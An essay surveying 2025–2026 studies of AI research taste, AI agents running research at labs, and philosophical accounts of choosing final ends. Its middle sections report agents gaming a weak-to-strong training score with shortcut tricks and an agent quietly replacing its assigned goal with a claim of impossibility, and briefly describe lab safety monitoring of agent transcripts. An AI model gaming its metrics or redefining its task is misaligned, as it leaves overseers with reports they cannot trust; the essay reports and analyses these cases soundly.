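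Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested how well models choose the next step in a line of research. They gave eight models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning paper, along with two possible next steps. One was the paper's own recommendation, and the other came from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same step both times. Random guessing would pick the paper's own recommendation both times on 25% of pairs, and the models did so on 45.0% to 67.5%.

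The models also disagreed with the authors consistently. Each model chose the step the authors didn't, whichever order the two were shown in, on 15.0% to 36.2% of the pairs. On 24 pairs, at least four models did so. The models often favoured a new method where the authors wanted better data or infrastructure, or chose to scale up a method that the authors would have refined. Most of these choices stayed the same when the request was reworded. They could reflect a shared mistake or a shared insight, and a comparison with the authors can't show which.

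Matching the authors may not take taste. A program that always picked the step whose text was more similar to the project description would have matched them on 80% of pairs, more than any of the models. Authors also sometimes list work as future work because they don't plan to do it themselves. In a small pilot, ten people made 95 choices on 23 of the pairs and agreed with the authors 61.1% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, which is easier. A model that changes its answer with the order is right in one of the two orders, so the best model would have scored at least 67.5% on the easier test. The two scores come from different sets of pairs, but the pilot gives no reason to think people are better at this task.

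Experts may not have a single taste to agree with. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, had seven quantum-computing researchers compare pairs of proposals. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and then estimates how much weight *w* each researcher gives to each criterion. Leaving out some refinements, it predicts that a researcher prefers proposal A to proposal B if

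*w*₁(*A*₁ − *B*₁) + *w*₂(*A*₂ − *B*₂) + … + *w*₆(*A*₆ − *B*₆) > 0

Suppose A scores two points higher than B on novelty, one point lower on generality, and the same on everything else. Someone who weights novelty and generality equally will prefer A, while someone who agrees on every score but gives generality three times the weight will prefer B. Two of the seven researchers did make opposing choices on the same pairs, and a benchmark that pools its experts' choices counts one of them as wrong.

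Whether AI can learn each researcher's taste is less certain. The system scored 0.693 on a scale where 1 is perfect, only slightly more than the 0.680 scored by a version that treated all the researchers alike. Each researcher had supplied only ten comparisons for the test.

### Agreement with what a field went on to do

A study can look at what experts chose to work on instead of asking for their opinions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared the proposals with the papers people published in the same areas between January and August 2026. A language model split each proposal and paper into its problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and checked which of these parts matched.

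Human papers also overlapped little, covering only about 11% to 14% of one another's ideas by the study's measure, which gives more credit for matching the rarer parts. The AI proposals reached on average 18% of that level, and 26% of the human level for overlap in the earlier papers they cited. Giving the agents a map of the field or letting them read each other's proposals made little difference. Even when the researchers produced as many proposals as there were human papers, up to 17 times more than before, the score levelled off far below the human one.

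The proposals resembled human papers more in the problems they addressed than in their approaches. In machine learning systems, for example, Llama 4 Scout at its best matched 12.1% of human papers on the problem and 1.3% on the approach. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models are better at choosing what to work on than how to pursue it. That would reverse the division of work many people expect, in which people pick the problem and AI finds the means. But human papers also match one another much less on approaches (4.0%) than on problems (28.3%), since an approach is more specific, and Llama 4 Scout was at roughly a third of the human level on both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the other model examined this closely, fits the conclusion better than Llama 4 Scout does.

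An AI proposal with no human counterpart might be a good idea that nobody has had yet. To find out, eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half human papers, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was widest on expected success, where the proposals scored 50 and the papers 71. Proposals with no human counterpart scored 47 on expected success, compared with 54 for those with one, so Zhong and colleagues take them to be weaker directions rather than missed opportunities.

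That inference depends on reviewers being able to foresee which ideas will succeed, and there is some evidence that experts can't. The reviewers also correctly identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, which may have affected their scores. Even by their own ratings, how many human ideas a model matched was a poor guide to the quality of its proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models and got the lowest ratings, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and scored higher than the human papers on soundness and contribution.

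The comparison also gives people an advantage, because a scientist who published in August 2026 could read papers from that spring, while the agents had nothing later than 2025. Most of the six models were small or cheap, so the 18% may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Which ideas worked

Experimental results can show which of two ideas is better without relying on anyone's opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that a machine-learning paper had compared on the same tests, and had GPT-4.1 predict which method did better. They trained it on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs it was right 77% of the time, up from about 52% before the training.

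For comparison, 25 experts in language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs. Their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%). The AI system was right on 29 (64.4%), even though it had to give the same answer whichever order the pair was shown in. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raises the human score to 27. The system clearly did better than the panel on these pairs, but it beat the best experts by only two pairs. The experts had only about nine minutes for each pair, far less than a scientist would spend choosing a project.

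The study's smallest test is its most convincing because it used unpublished ideas. Published papers are a biased sample, since researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to the old one. Wen and colleagues obtained 35 ideas, half of them AI-generated, that other researchers had already carried out, spending an average of 103 hours on each. This gave 33 usable comparisons between a new idea and an existing method, and the system being tested correctly predicted the winner in 21. Someone guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

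Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, put this kind of choice to work. Their AI agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor to write a program that solves a machine-learning problem. At each step it can produce many candidate programs quickly, but running them takes time. The researchers had it produce 15, and a language model chose which one to run. The final score is 0 for the worst result and 1 for the best published one:

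| How the agent chose among 15 candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model read the plans, code and earlier results | 0.711 |
| A model also ran five-minute trials | 0.729 |
| Ran them all at no cost in time and kept the best | 0.748 |

With either way of choosing, the agent got as far in about 15 hours as it did in 24 with random choice. By the measure the agent could see, the short trials captured about 70% of the gain that perfect foresight at each step would have brought. The effect on any single run is modest. An agent with a chooser beat one without it about 59% of the time, with a margin of error that just excludes 50%. The benchmark compares the models with random choice, so it doesn't show whether a researcher would have picked better candidates.

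It does show that taste matters less where trying things out is quick. In a separate test on pairs of candidates, three leading models that could only read and reason chose correctly 65% to 67% of the time. A model that could run trials chose correctly 79% of the time when given five minutes and 84% when given four hours. The malaria foundation can't run a vaccine trial in five minutes, so it has to rely on judging ideas in advance far more than a software laboratory does.

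In both studies, people had already set the goal. The models chose between ways of doing well on a given test and didn't have to decide whether the test was worthwhile. Of the five levels of decision, this is mostly planning. The studies are the best evidence that AI can beat experts at part of research taste, the part closest to execution.

### Training on community feedback

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used reinforcement learning without an automatic check on success by basing the rewards on how other scientists reacted. They defined a paper's potential impact as the number of citations it is expected to receive over all future years.

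The researchers first made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had far more citations. Without this matching, a model could do well just by picking older papers and papers from crowded fields.

Next they trained a judge. It reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons in writing, and says which paper has more citations. It makes several attempts at each pair and gets a reward *r* of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training then strengthens or weakens each attempt according to how it compares with the rest of the group:

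(*r* − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If six of eight attempts are right, each right one gets about +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If only two are right, each right one gets +1.73. The judge therefore learns most from a rare success on a hard pair, and nothing from a pair that every attempt gets right.

In the last step, the judge trains an idea generator. The generator reads a well-cited paper and proposes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares each idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight ideas, one that beats five of its seven rivals earns 5/7, or about 0.71. No person has to rate the ideas, so training can cover thousands of papers.

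The larger version of the judge picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted only if it was right whichever paper came first. The judge did as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, and a version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, so a good general model can already pick the more cited paper most of the time. The trained judge also predicted well which paper got more attention online, which suggests that it learned, in part, to recognize what attracts notice.

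The results for the generator are weaker evidence. A panel of three language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the generator's ideas still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the gain over an even split therefore came from training against any judge, and training the judge on citations added 8.5 points. Nobody carried out the ideas. Training a generator to produce ideas that one language model prefers may simply make other language models prefer them too, and in an earlier study that Zhong and colleagues cite, AI ideas lost some of their advantage over human ones once people had tried them.

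In *LLMs Learn Scientific Taste from Institutional Traces across the Social Sciences* (2026), Ziqin Gong, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou use publication decisions, rather than citations, as feedback from the scientific community. A journal decides within months, whereas citations take years to build up, but its decision reflects the taste of a few editors and reviewers. A model trained on such decisions would learn to match their taste, even where they are too cautious.

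### Why the results diverge

The scores are easier to compare next to what a coin would get, since some studies counted an answer only if the model gave it in both orders:

| Task | Best AI score | Coin flips | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the safety proposal an expert preferred | 60% | 50% | 77% |
| Pick the next step the authors recommended | 67.5% | 25% | 61.1% in one order, where a coin gets 50% |
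| Pick the method that worked better (45 pairs) | 64.4% | 25% | 48.9% in one order, where a coin gets 50% |
| Pick the paper with more citations | 82.7% | 25% | – |

Training explains part of the difference. Wen and colleagues' model improved from about 52% to 77% after training on past results, while the models in *TASTE* were given at most a few examples. Those models might do much better after training on thousands of expert preferences, but nobody has collected that many.

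The results also differ partly because some tests offered more similar options than others. Tong and colleagues paired papers with very unequal citation counts. The proposals in *TASTE* all came from one model, which had already discarded its weaker attempts, so the differences between them were subtle. In business decisions, too, models ranked Kickstarter projects well but near-identical web pages badly. GPT-5.4 was good at predicting citations, but its successor GPT-5.6 Sol was near chance on *TASTE*, which suggests that the task matters more here than the model's general ability.

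Choosing between two ideas is also easier than coming up with one. The agents in *IdeaTaste* had to write their own proposals, which could fail in many ways. The high scores for choosing would be more relevant if the foundation asked an AI to rank ten vaccine projects that scientists had submitted, and the low scores for proposing would be more relevant if it asked the AI what to work on.

### Why copying people cannot show better taste

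Suppose experts pick the better of two ideas in 75 of 100 pairs. If models are scored by how often they agree with the experts, a model that always picks the better idea scores only 75, because the 25 pairs where the experts were wrong count as its errors. A model that copies every expert choice, including the mistakes, scores 100.

Comparing the model with a second expert helps only if experts make different mistakes. If each is right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

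0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

The perfect model's 75% would then stand out. But if all the experts are wrong about the same 25 pairs, perhaps because they follow the same fashion or had the same teacher, the second expert scores 100% and the perfect model still scores 75%. So a model that beat the 77% in *TASTE* might have better taste than the researchers, or it might only be good at predicting what they tend to think. A model trained on many people's choices can beat each of them by averaging out their individual mistakes, but it has no way to learn about a mistake they all make.

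Comparing an AI's proposals with what a field went on to do has the same problem on a larger scale. Scientists work on what they can get funded and what excites their colleagues, and if everybody overlooked a direction, there are no papers for the AI's proposal to match.

Measured outcomes avoid this, because an experiment can prove the experts wrong, but like the foundation's own records, they seldom cover rejected ideas. Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. A paper that shows a popular approach cannot work may get few citations even if it saves other scientists years of effort. A malaria vaccine that works only in places with few laboratories may also produce few citing papers. Anyone who trains an AI on citations is therefore deciding how much such results are worth.

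### A test built on disagreements

The informative cases are those where AI and experts disagree, and a funder could look for them. It could collect several hundred proposals, group them in pairs, and have an AI and a panel of scientists separately record which proposal in each pair they would choose. It would then pay for both projects in each pair on which they disagreed. Neither the teams doing the work nor the people judging the results should know who favoured which project. Existing studies have almost no outcomes for ideas that experts would have turned down, and this test would provide them.

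Such a test would be expensive. If the AI is right in 60% of the disagreements, the foundation would need about 200 pairs of projects to have a good chance of distinguishing the AI's record from luck. At 103 hours a project, as in Wen and colleagues' unpublished set, those 400 projects would take around 41,000 hours, or about 20 years of one person's work. If the AI is right 70% of the time, about 50 pairs would be enough. In machine learning, AI agents could do much of the work, so a company or a government could afford even the 200-pair test.

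Everyone involved would have to agree on several measures of success before the work starts. These might include whether other laboratories can repeat the result, whether anyone uses it, and whether a new panel of scientists, told the outcome but not who chose the project, thinks it was worth the money. If the AI's choices did better on all of these, people with different views of what science is for could accept that it had chosen better. If its choices did better only on citations, people would argue about whether citations were the right goal.

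An AI's choices of vaccine research are hard to test because a project can take ten years, and by then nobody would be using the model that picked it. Researchers could shorten the wait by training a model only on text written before, say, 2010 and asking it to choose among the applications a funder received that year. They would know how the funded projects turned out, and also some of the rejected ones, since applicants whom one funder turns down often find money elsewhere. But the model would have to choose well using only what was known in 2010, and there is much less text from before 2010 to train it on.

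## Who chooses the direction in AI-run research today

AI agents now do much of the research at the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

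That shows who has the authority. To find out who actually directs a project, we need to ask who chose the problem, the measure of success, and the steps.

### Wrong turns in research sessions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes a study of how well Claude models choose the next step in research. The study used sessions from January to March in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher took an unhelpful detour before the session got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each model's proposed step was better than the researcher's.

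Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

This result comes only from moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview chooses better than they do. Suppose two doctors are equally good at diagnosis but make different mistakes. If we look only at patients the first doctor misdiagnosed, the second will seem far better. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

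The two results allow a rough calculation. Suppose a model wins 64% of the time when the researcher is about to take a detour and 20% of the time otherwise. If a share *q* of all moments are detours, the model wins overall at a rate of

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

This is more than half only if *q* is above about 68%. So researchers would usually do better to follow their own choice unless they went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. The calculation is crude because many steps are neither clearly wrong nor clearly strong.

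The judge's hindsight also affects both results, and may have made the models look too good in the first test and too bad in the second. When the researcher took a detour, the researcher's step had already gone badly, but nobody had tried the model's step, which might have gone badly too. When the researcher's move was strong, it had already worked, which put the model at a disadvantage. Anthropic ran the second test to check for bias, and the 20% result shows that the judge doesn't simply prefer whatever Claude suggests. But a fairer study would pick moments at random, carry out both steps, and compare what happened.

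The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because it compares models on the same moments. It suggests that models are getting better at choosing steps, although with 129 moments each figure could be off by eight or nine points. In all these sessions, the researcher had already chosen what to investigate.

### What it means for Claude to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which a research institute listed more than sixty tasks that go into building AI and rated how far AI had automated each one:

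| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up |
| 2 – assists | Speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives |
| 3 – collaborates | Does large parts under close human direction |
| 4 – leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 – autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

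IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic applied the scale. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and organised them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on over 90%, but did none of the measured work autonomously.

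These levels describe who carries out a task, regardless of who decided it was worth doing. At level 4, someone still makes the request, so Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research while people chose every project.

AI could also gain a lot of influence without changing the 26% total much. Epoch AI suggests sorting records of AI use into categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". Claude would have more say over the direction of research if it led only the second kind of task than if it led only the first, so a breakdown by task would be more informative than the total.

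Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. But Anthropic said in June that large gaps remained in Claude's judgment when choosing goals, so the remaining tasks may be harder.

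Level 4 also requires a person to supervise and approve the work, but this can involve very little human review. Anthropic's safety monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a further check, and about 50 of the most urgent go to a person. These checks look for dangerous behaviour, and researchers may examine their own agents' results much more closely. But if researchers reviewed a similarly small share of research plans, the agents would in practice choose most of the plans.

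### Agents with a score to improve

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose the problem and the measure of success, and AI agents chose most of the steps. The problem was how a weak AI model can help train a stronger one. Researchers study it because people may one day have to oversee AI systems more capable than they are. The weak model stands in for those people.

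The measure was how much of the gap between the two models a training method closed:

(trained model's result − weak teacher's result) ÷ (best possible result − weak teacher's result)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could get 80% with ideal training. A method that brings the strong model to 70% would close half the gap and score 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared their findings and decided what to try next.

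*When AI builds itself* describes setting the direction as the only meaningful role that people played. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's inner workings or giving some of the data more weight. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored below 0.7, which was still almost three times the researchers' score. When people instead prescribed a detailed order of work, the agents did much worse. The malaria foundation might find the same if it paid several teams to look for a vaccine. It could ask each team to start from a different idea without telling it which experiments to run.

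People also had to stop agents from gaming the score. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a coding task, an agent that was supposed to predict whether a program worked ran it to find out. Both tricks improved the score without showing how a weak model can teach a strong one. The researchers knew that this was the purpose of the score, so they were able to disqualify both tricks.

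The agents' best method also worked on tasks they had not seen, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its products, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic suggests that agents can make up for a lack of taste by running many low-cost experiments. That seems plausible when every attempt can be scored, but somebody still has to choose a score that reflects what people want.

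### Agents without a score

Agents did much worse in a study that gave them no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading machine-learning conference but were not yet public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character.

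The papers' authors wrote out the questions without hinting at a promising approach. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and a separate budget for experiments. The authors then graded its papers as if reviewing them for the conference. As in Anthropic's experiment, people chose the problem and the measure while AI chose the steps. But the measure here was whether the work was good enough for a conference, which an agent can't check after each experiment the way it can check a score.

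The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical fault themselves. Their first ideas were similar to the authors' own, but within ten hours they had dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests, often on hand-picked or artificial data. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

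The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended accepting a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

In the other project, the agent was supposed to design a detector, but after several attempts failed, it argued instead that no detector of that kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". An agent that controls only the steps can therefore change the goal if nobody stops it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the agent had to produce a paper and could not just report that it had failed, which may have encouraged the change.

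The study covers only two questions, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. Some of its leading authors disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is near. However, a second system, running GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a separate evaluation, also concluded that research agents behave more like engineers improving a product than like fully autonomous researchers.

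Stronger models have come out since the study by Kirgis and colleagues. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the institute's own work. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee. The test doesn't measure the choice of direction separately, so it would be worth repeating the Kirgis study with the newer models.

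The difference between the two experiments suggests that agents can seem good at choosing a direction largely because they have a good measure of their results. With a score, an agent can see that an approach has failed and that it should try another. Without one, it has to judge how much evidence justifies giving up on an idea, and these agents judged badly.

### Solving a famous problem

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

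People had already decided that the question was worth asking. Mathematicians had studied it for decades, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven problems with a prize of $1 million each. The institute also specified what would count as a solution. The proof is evidence of the agents' extraordinary ability to find the steps to a goal that people had set.

Even the origin of the steps is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people also supplied part of the approach.

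Evidence that AI can choose problems in mathematics would be an AI system posing a question that nobody had listed and that mathematicians later found important, perhaps because answering it explained something they had not understood. That could take years to establish, whereas a computer can check a proof much sooner.

### When AI picks the problem

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who studies AI, games and creativity, has let agents choose the problem as well. In *Advice for young researchers*, Togelius (2026) says you can now ask an agent to think of a research idea, do the work and write the paper. In his experience, the papers are usually "fairly solid but also quite boring". They make modest progress on minor problems, with good statistics and terrible writing, but a PhD student could once have been proud of one as a first paper.

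This differs from the other cases in who chose the problem:

| Case | Problem | Measure of success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research sessions | Researchers | A Claude judge, in the study | Researchers working with Claude |
| A weak model teaching a strong one | Researchers | Researchers | Agents, after vague suggestions from people |
| Two unpublished questions | The papers' authors | The same authors | Agents |
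| Navier–Stokes | Mathematicians | The Clay Mathematics Institute | Agents, though the source of the method is disputed |
| Papers on an AI's own idea | AI | Togelius, as a reader | AI |

Togelius describes an impression from one field, and he doesn't report how many papers he read or compare them blind with students' papers. Still, his account fits the companies' data. Agents have become very good at carrying out research, but Anthropic still sees people as better at choosing which problems matter. His account also fits the benchmark results in which AI proposals scored below human papers. However, a boring first paper isn't evidence of a permanent limit, since many students who write one later learn to choose better problems.

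Togelius also describes how people could lose control of the direction without deciding to give it up. What he calls "understanding debt" builds up when agents have done so much of a project that the researcher no longer knows what is going on. The researcher can keep giving instructions, but they get worse because they no longer rest on an understanding of the work. He has several half-finished projects that he expects never to publish for this reason.

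Senior professors already direct research that their students and postdocs carry out. Togelius expects AI to let people do this earlier in their careers, so that PhD programmes become more like art schools, where students develop a personal style and a taste in questions. But today's professors learned their field partly by doing the work themselves. Students who hand that work to AI agents from the start may find it harder to gain the understanding they need to direct research well.

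### Records that would show who decides

Outsiders can't yet check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on unusually deep access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Progress could also speed up with people still choosing every direction, because a researcher with many agents can pursue more ideas.

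Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track how they use AI in high-stakes decisions and how researchers divide their time, and that they survey their staff. These records would help show who chooses the direction of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) has since included data on where its researchers spend their time. Time is only a partial guide, though, because someone could choose a year's projects in an afternoon, or spend weeks reading AI proposals and approve them all.

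A record of each project would show more directly who chose its direction. It would state who first proposed the problem, what the alternatives were, who chose the measure of success, and whether anyone later changed the problem or the measure. It would also list proposals that never went ahead. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's staff, working with its models, now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue, so its choices among those ideas would be especially informative. If a researcher developed an idea in conversation with a model, the company could keep the conversation and ask outsiders who had contributed what.

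Companies could also publish how often people reject an AI's proposed direction and what reasons they give. A low rejection rate could mean either that the proposals were good or that reviewers weren't reading them carefully. To find out which, a company could occasionally include a proposal with a serious flaw, such as an experiment that could not answer its question. If reviewers approved most of these too, the AI would be choosing the direction, even if the company's rules gave that decision to people.

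## Whether ultimate ends can be chosen well or badly

A company can hide a flawed experiment among an AI's proposals because researchers agree on what makes an experiment flawed, but to hide a flawed final end, it would first have to say what makes an end flawed. If the malaria foundation's trustees want fewer children to die, and an AI tells them to care just as much about brain damage, the AI may be correcting them or only changing what they want. Philosophers have four main ways of telling the difference, and AI could surpass people at choosing final ends under only some of them.

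### Four accounts of a better end

David Hume thought that reason serves desires, so it cannot show that someone is wrong to want something for its own sake. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. For Hume, people's mistakes are about facts. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a man who wants his new puppy to be happy, unaware that it is a robot with no feelings. The man is wrong about the robot, but his concern for puppies is not an error. If Hume is right, an AI could correct many such beliefs and find better means, but it could not be better at choosing final ends, because no final end is mistaken.

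Other philosophers think desires can be mistaken by the person's own standards. Peter Railton held that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want you to want in your actual situation. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a man is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows giving the money to a malaria charity could save several lives. If he vividly imagined what saving those lives means, he would rather give the money away, so on the idealised-preference view, buying the piano is a mistake.

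An AI could choose better ends in this sense by predicting what people would want on reflection better than they can. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that AI would find moral truths easier to learn if they were facts about people's attitudes, because we can check what people would care about in other circumstances. We can do this when the change in circumstances is small. Researchers can have the man spend a week in a malaria ward and ask him again about the piano, but nobody can give him all the relevant information and see what he wants then.

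Immanuel Kant thought that reason constrains ends directly, whatever a person wants. One of his tests is whether you could will that everyone act on your principle. If the foundation lied to trial volunteers whenever lying helped its research, it would rely on trust that would disappear if every researcher did the same. The lie would also violate Kant's requirement to treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means.

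An AI might apply Kant's tests more consistently than people, who tend to make exceptions for themselves. But the result can depend on how someone words the principle. "Lie to volunteers when it helps" may fail, while "lie to volunteers when a thousand lives depend on it" is harder to judge, and choosing the wording already takes moral judgment. Many ends also pass the tests, including fighting malaria and fighting pneumonia, so an AI that applied them perfectly could rule out bad ends without being able to say which good one to pursue.

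Moral realists believe that there are facts about value that hold whatever anyone wants. Derek Parfit defended this with an example that Bostrom (2012) quotes in *The Superintelligent Will*. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would rather face agony on a Tuesday than a slight pain on a Wednesday. He knows all the facts and isn't confused about any of them. Parfit still thought his preference was irrational, because the agony gives him a reason to avoid it whether or not he cares.

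On this view, a better end is one that fits the facts about value, and AI could surpass people by discovering more of these facts. How anyone discovers them is hard to explain. *The despair of normative realism bot* explains that some realists consider them "over and above" the facts about the natural world. If so, no instrument would detect them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people seem to know some philosophical truths even though evolution selected their ancestors for reproduction, not philosophy. AI could plausibly copy whatever lets people know these truths.

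But the values AI would copy from people might be unreliable. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that challenge people's values by pointing to their evolutionary origins. If natural selection made parents favour their own children whether or not this is right, the strength of parents' feeling is poor evidence that they should. An AI trained on what parents have written could learn the same preference without having any better evidence for it.

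| Account | What makes an end better | Could AI choose better ends than people? |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | Nothing, since no final end is mistaken | No, though it could correct beliefs and find better means |
| Idealised preferences | The person would hold it on reflection | Yes, if it predicts that reflection better than the person can |
| Kant | It passes the tests of reason | Partly, by ruling out bad ends more reliably |
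| Moral realism | It fits the facts about value | Yes, if it can discover those facts |

### Intelligence without good ends

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This can look like an argument for Hume and against Parfit. An agent of any intelligence might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an agent whose goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

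Much depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Parfit's man could have all these skills and use them to schedule every painful dental appointment for a Tuesday. If Parfit is right, the man is not fully rational, but he can still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, which would support the thesis. If he was right, learning that torture is wrong would not stop an agent that had no desire to avoid wrongdoing. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's theory. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate people, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. So the thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and act on.

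The orthogonality thesis is also a claim about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't mean that giving a superintelligent system whatever goal one likes would be easy in practice. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. We can't infer from either version which goals are likely, and training on human writing may make goals that people recognise more likely than others. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines moral realism as one of four possible weak points in that framework. Realism would threaten the thesis only if high intelligence guaranteed that an agent would both learn the moral facts and act on them.

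So the thesis gives good reason not to assume that a very intelligent AI will have good ends, but no reason to think that it can't learn what good ends are. An AI might know exactly how much a child's brain damage matters and have no interest in preventing it, much as a fraudster can understand honesty. If the trustees asked such an AI for advice, its moral knowledge would help them only if it answered honestly.

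### Letting AI work out the ends

Some researchers have proposed giving AI a method for finding good ends instead of a list of them. Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. In *Indirect normativity*, an encyclopedia entry on an online forum, Pablo gives the example of defining an AI's values as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

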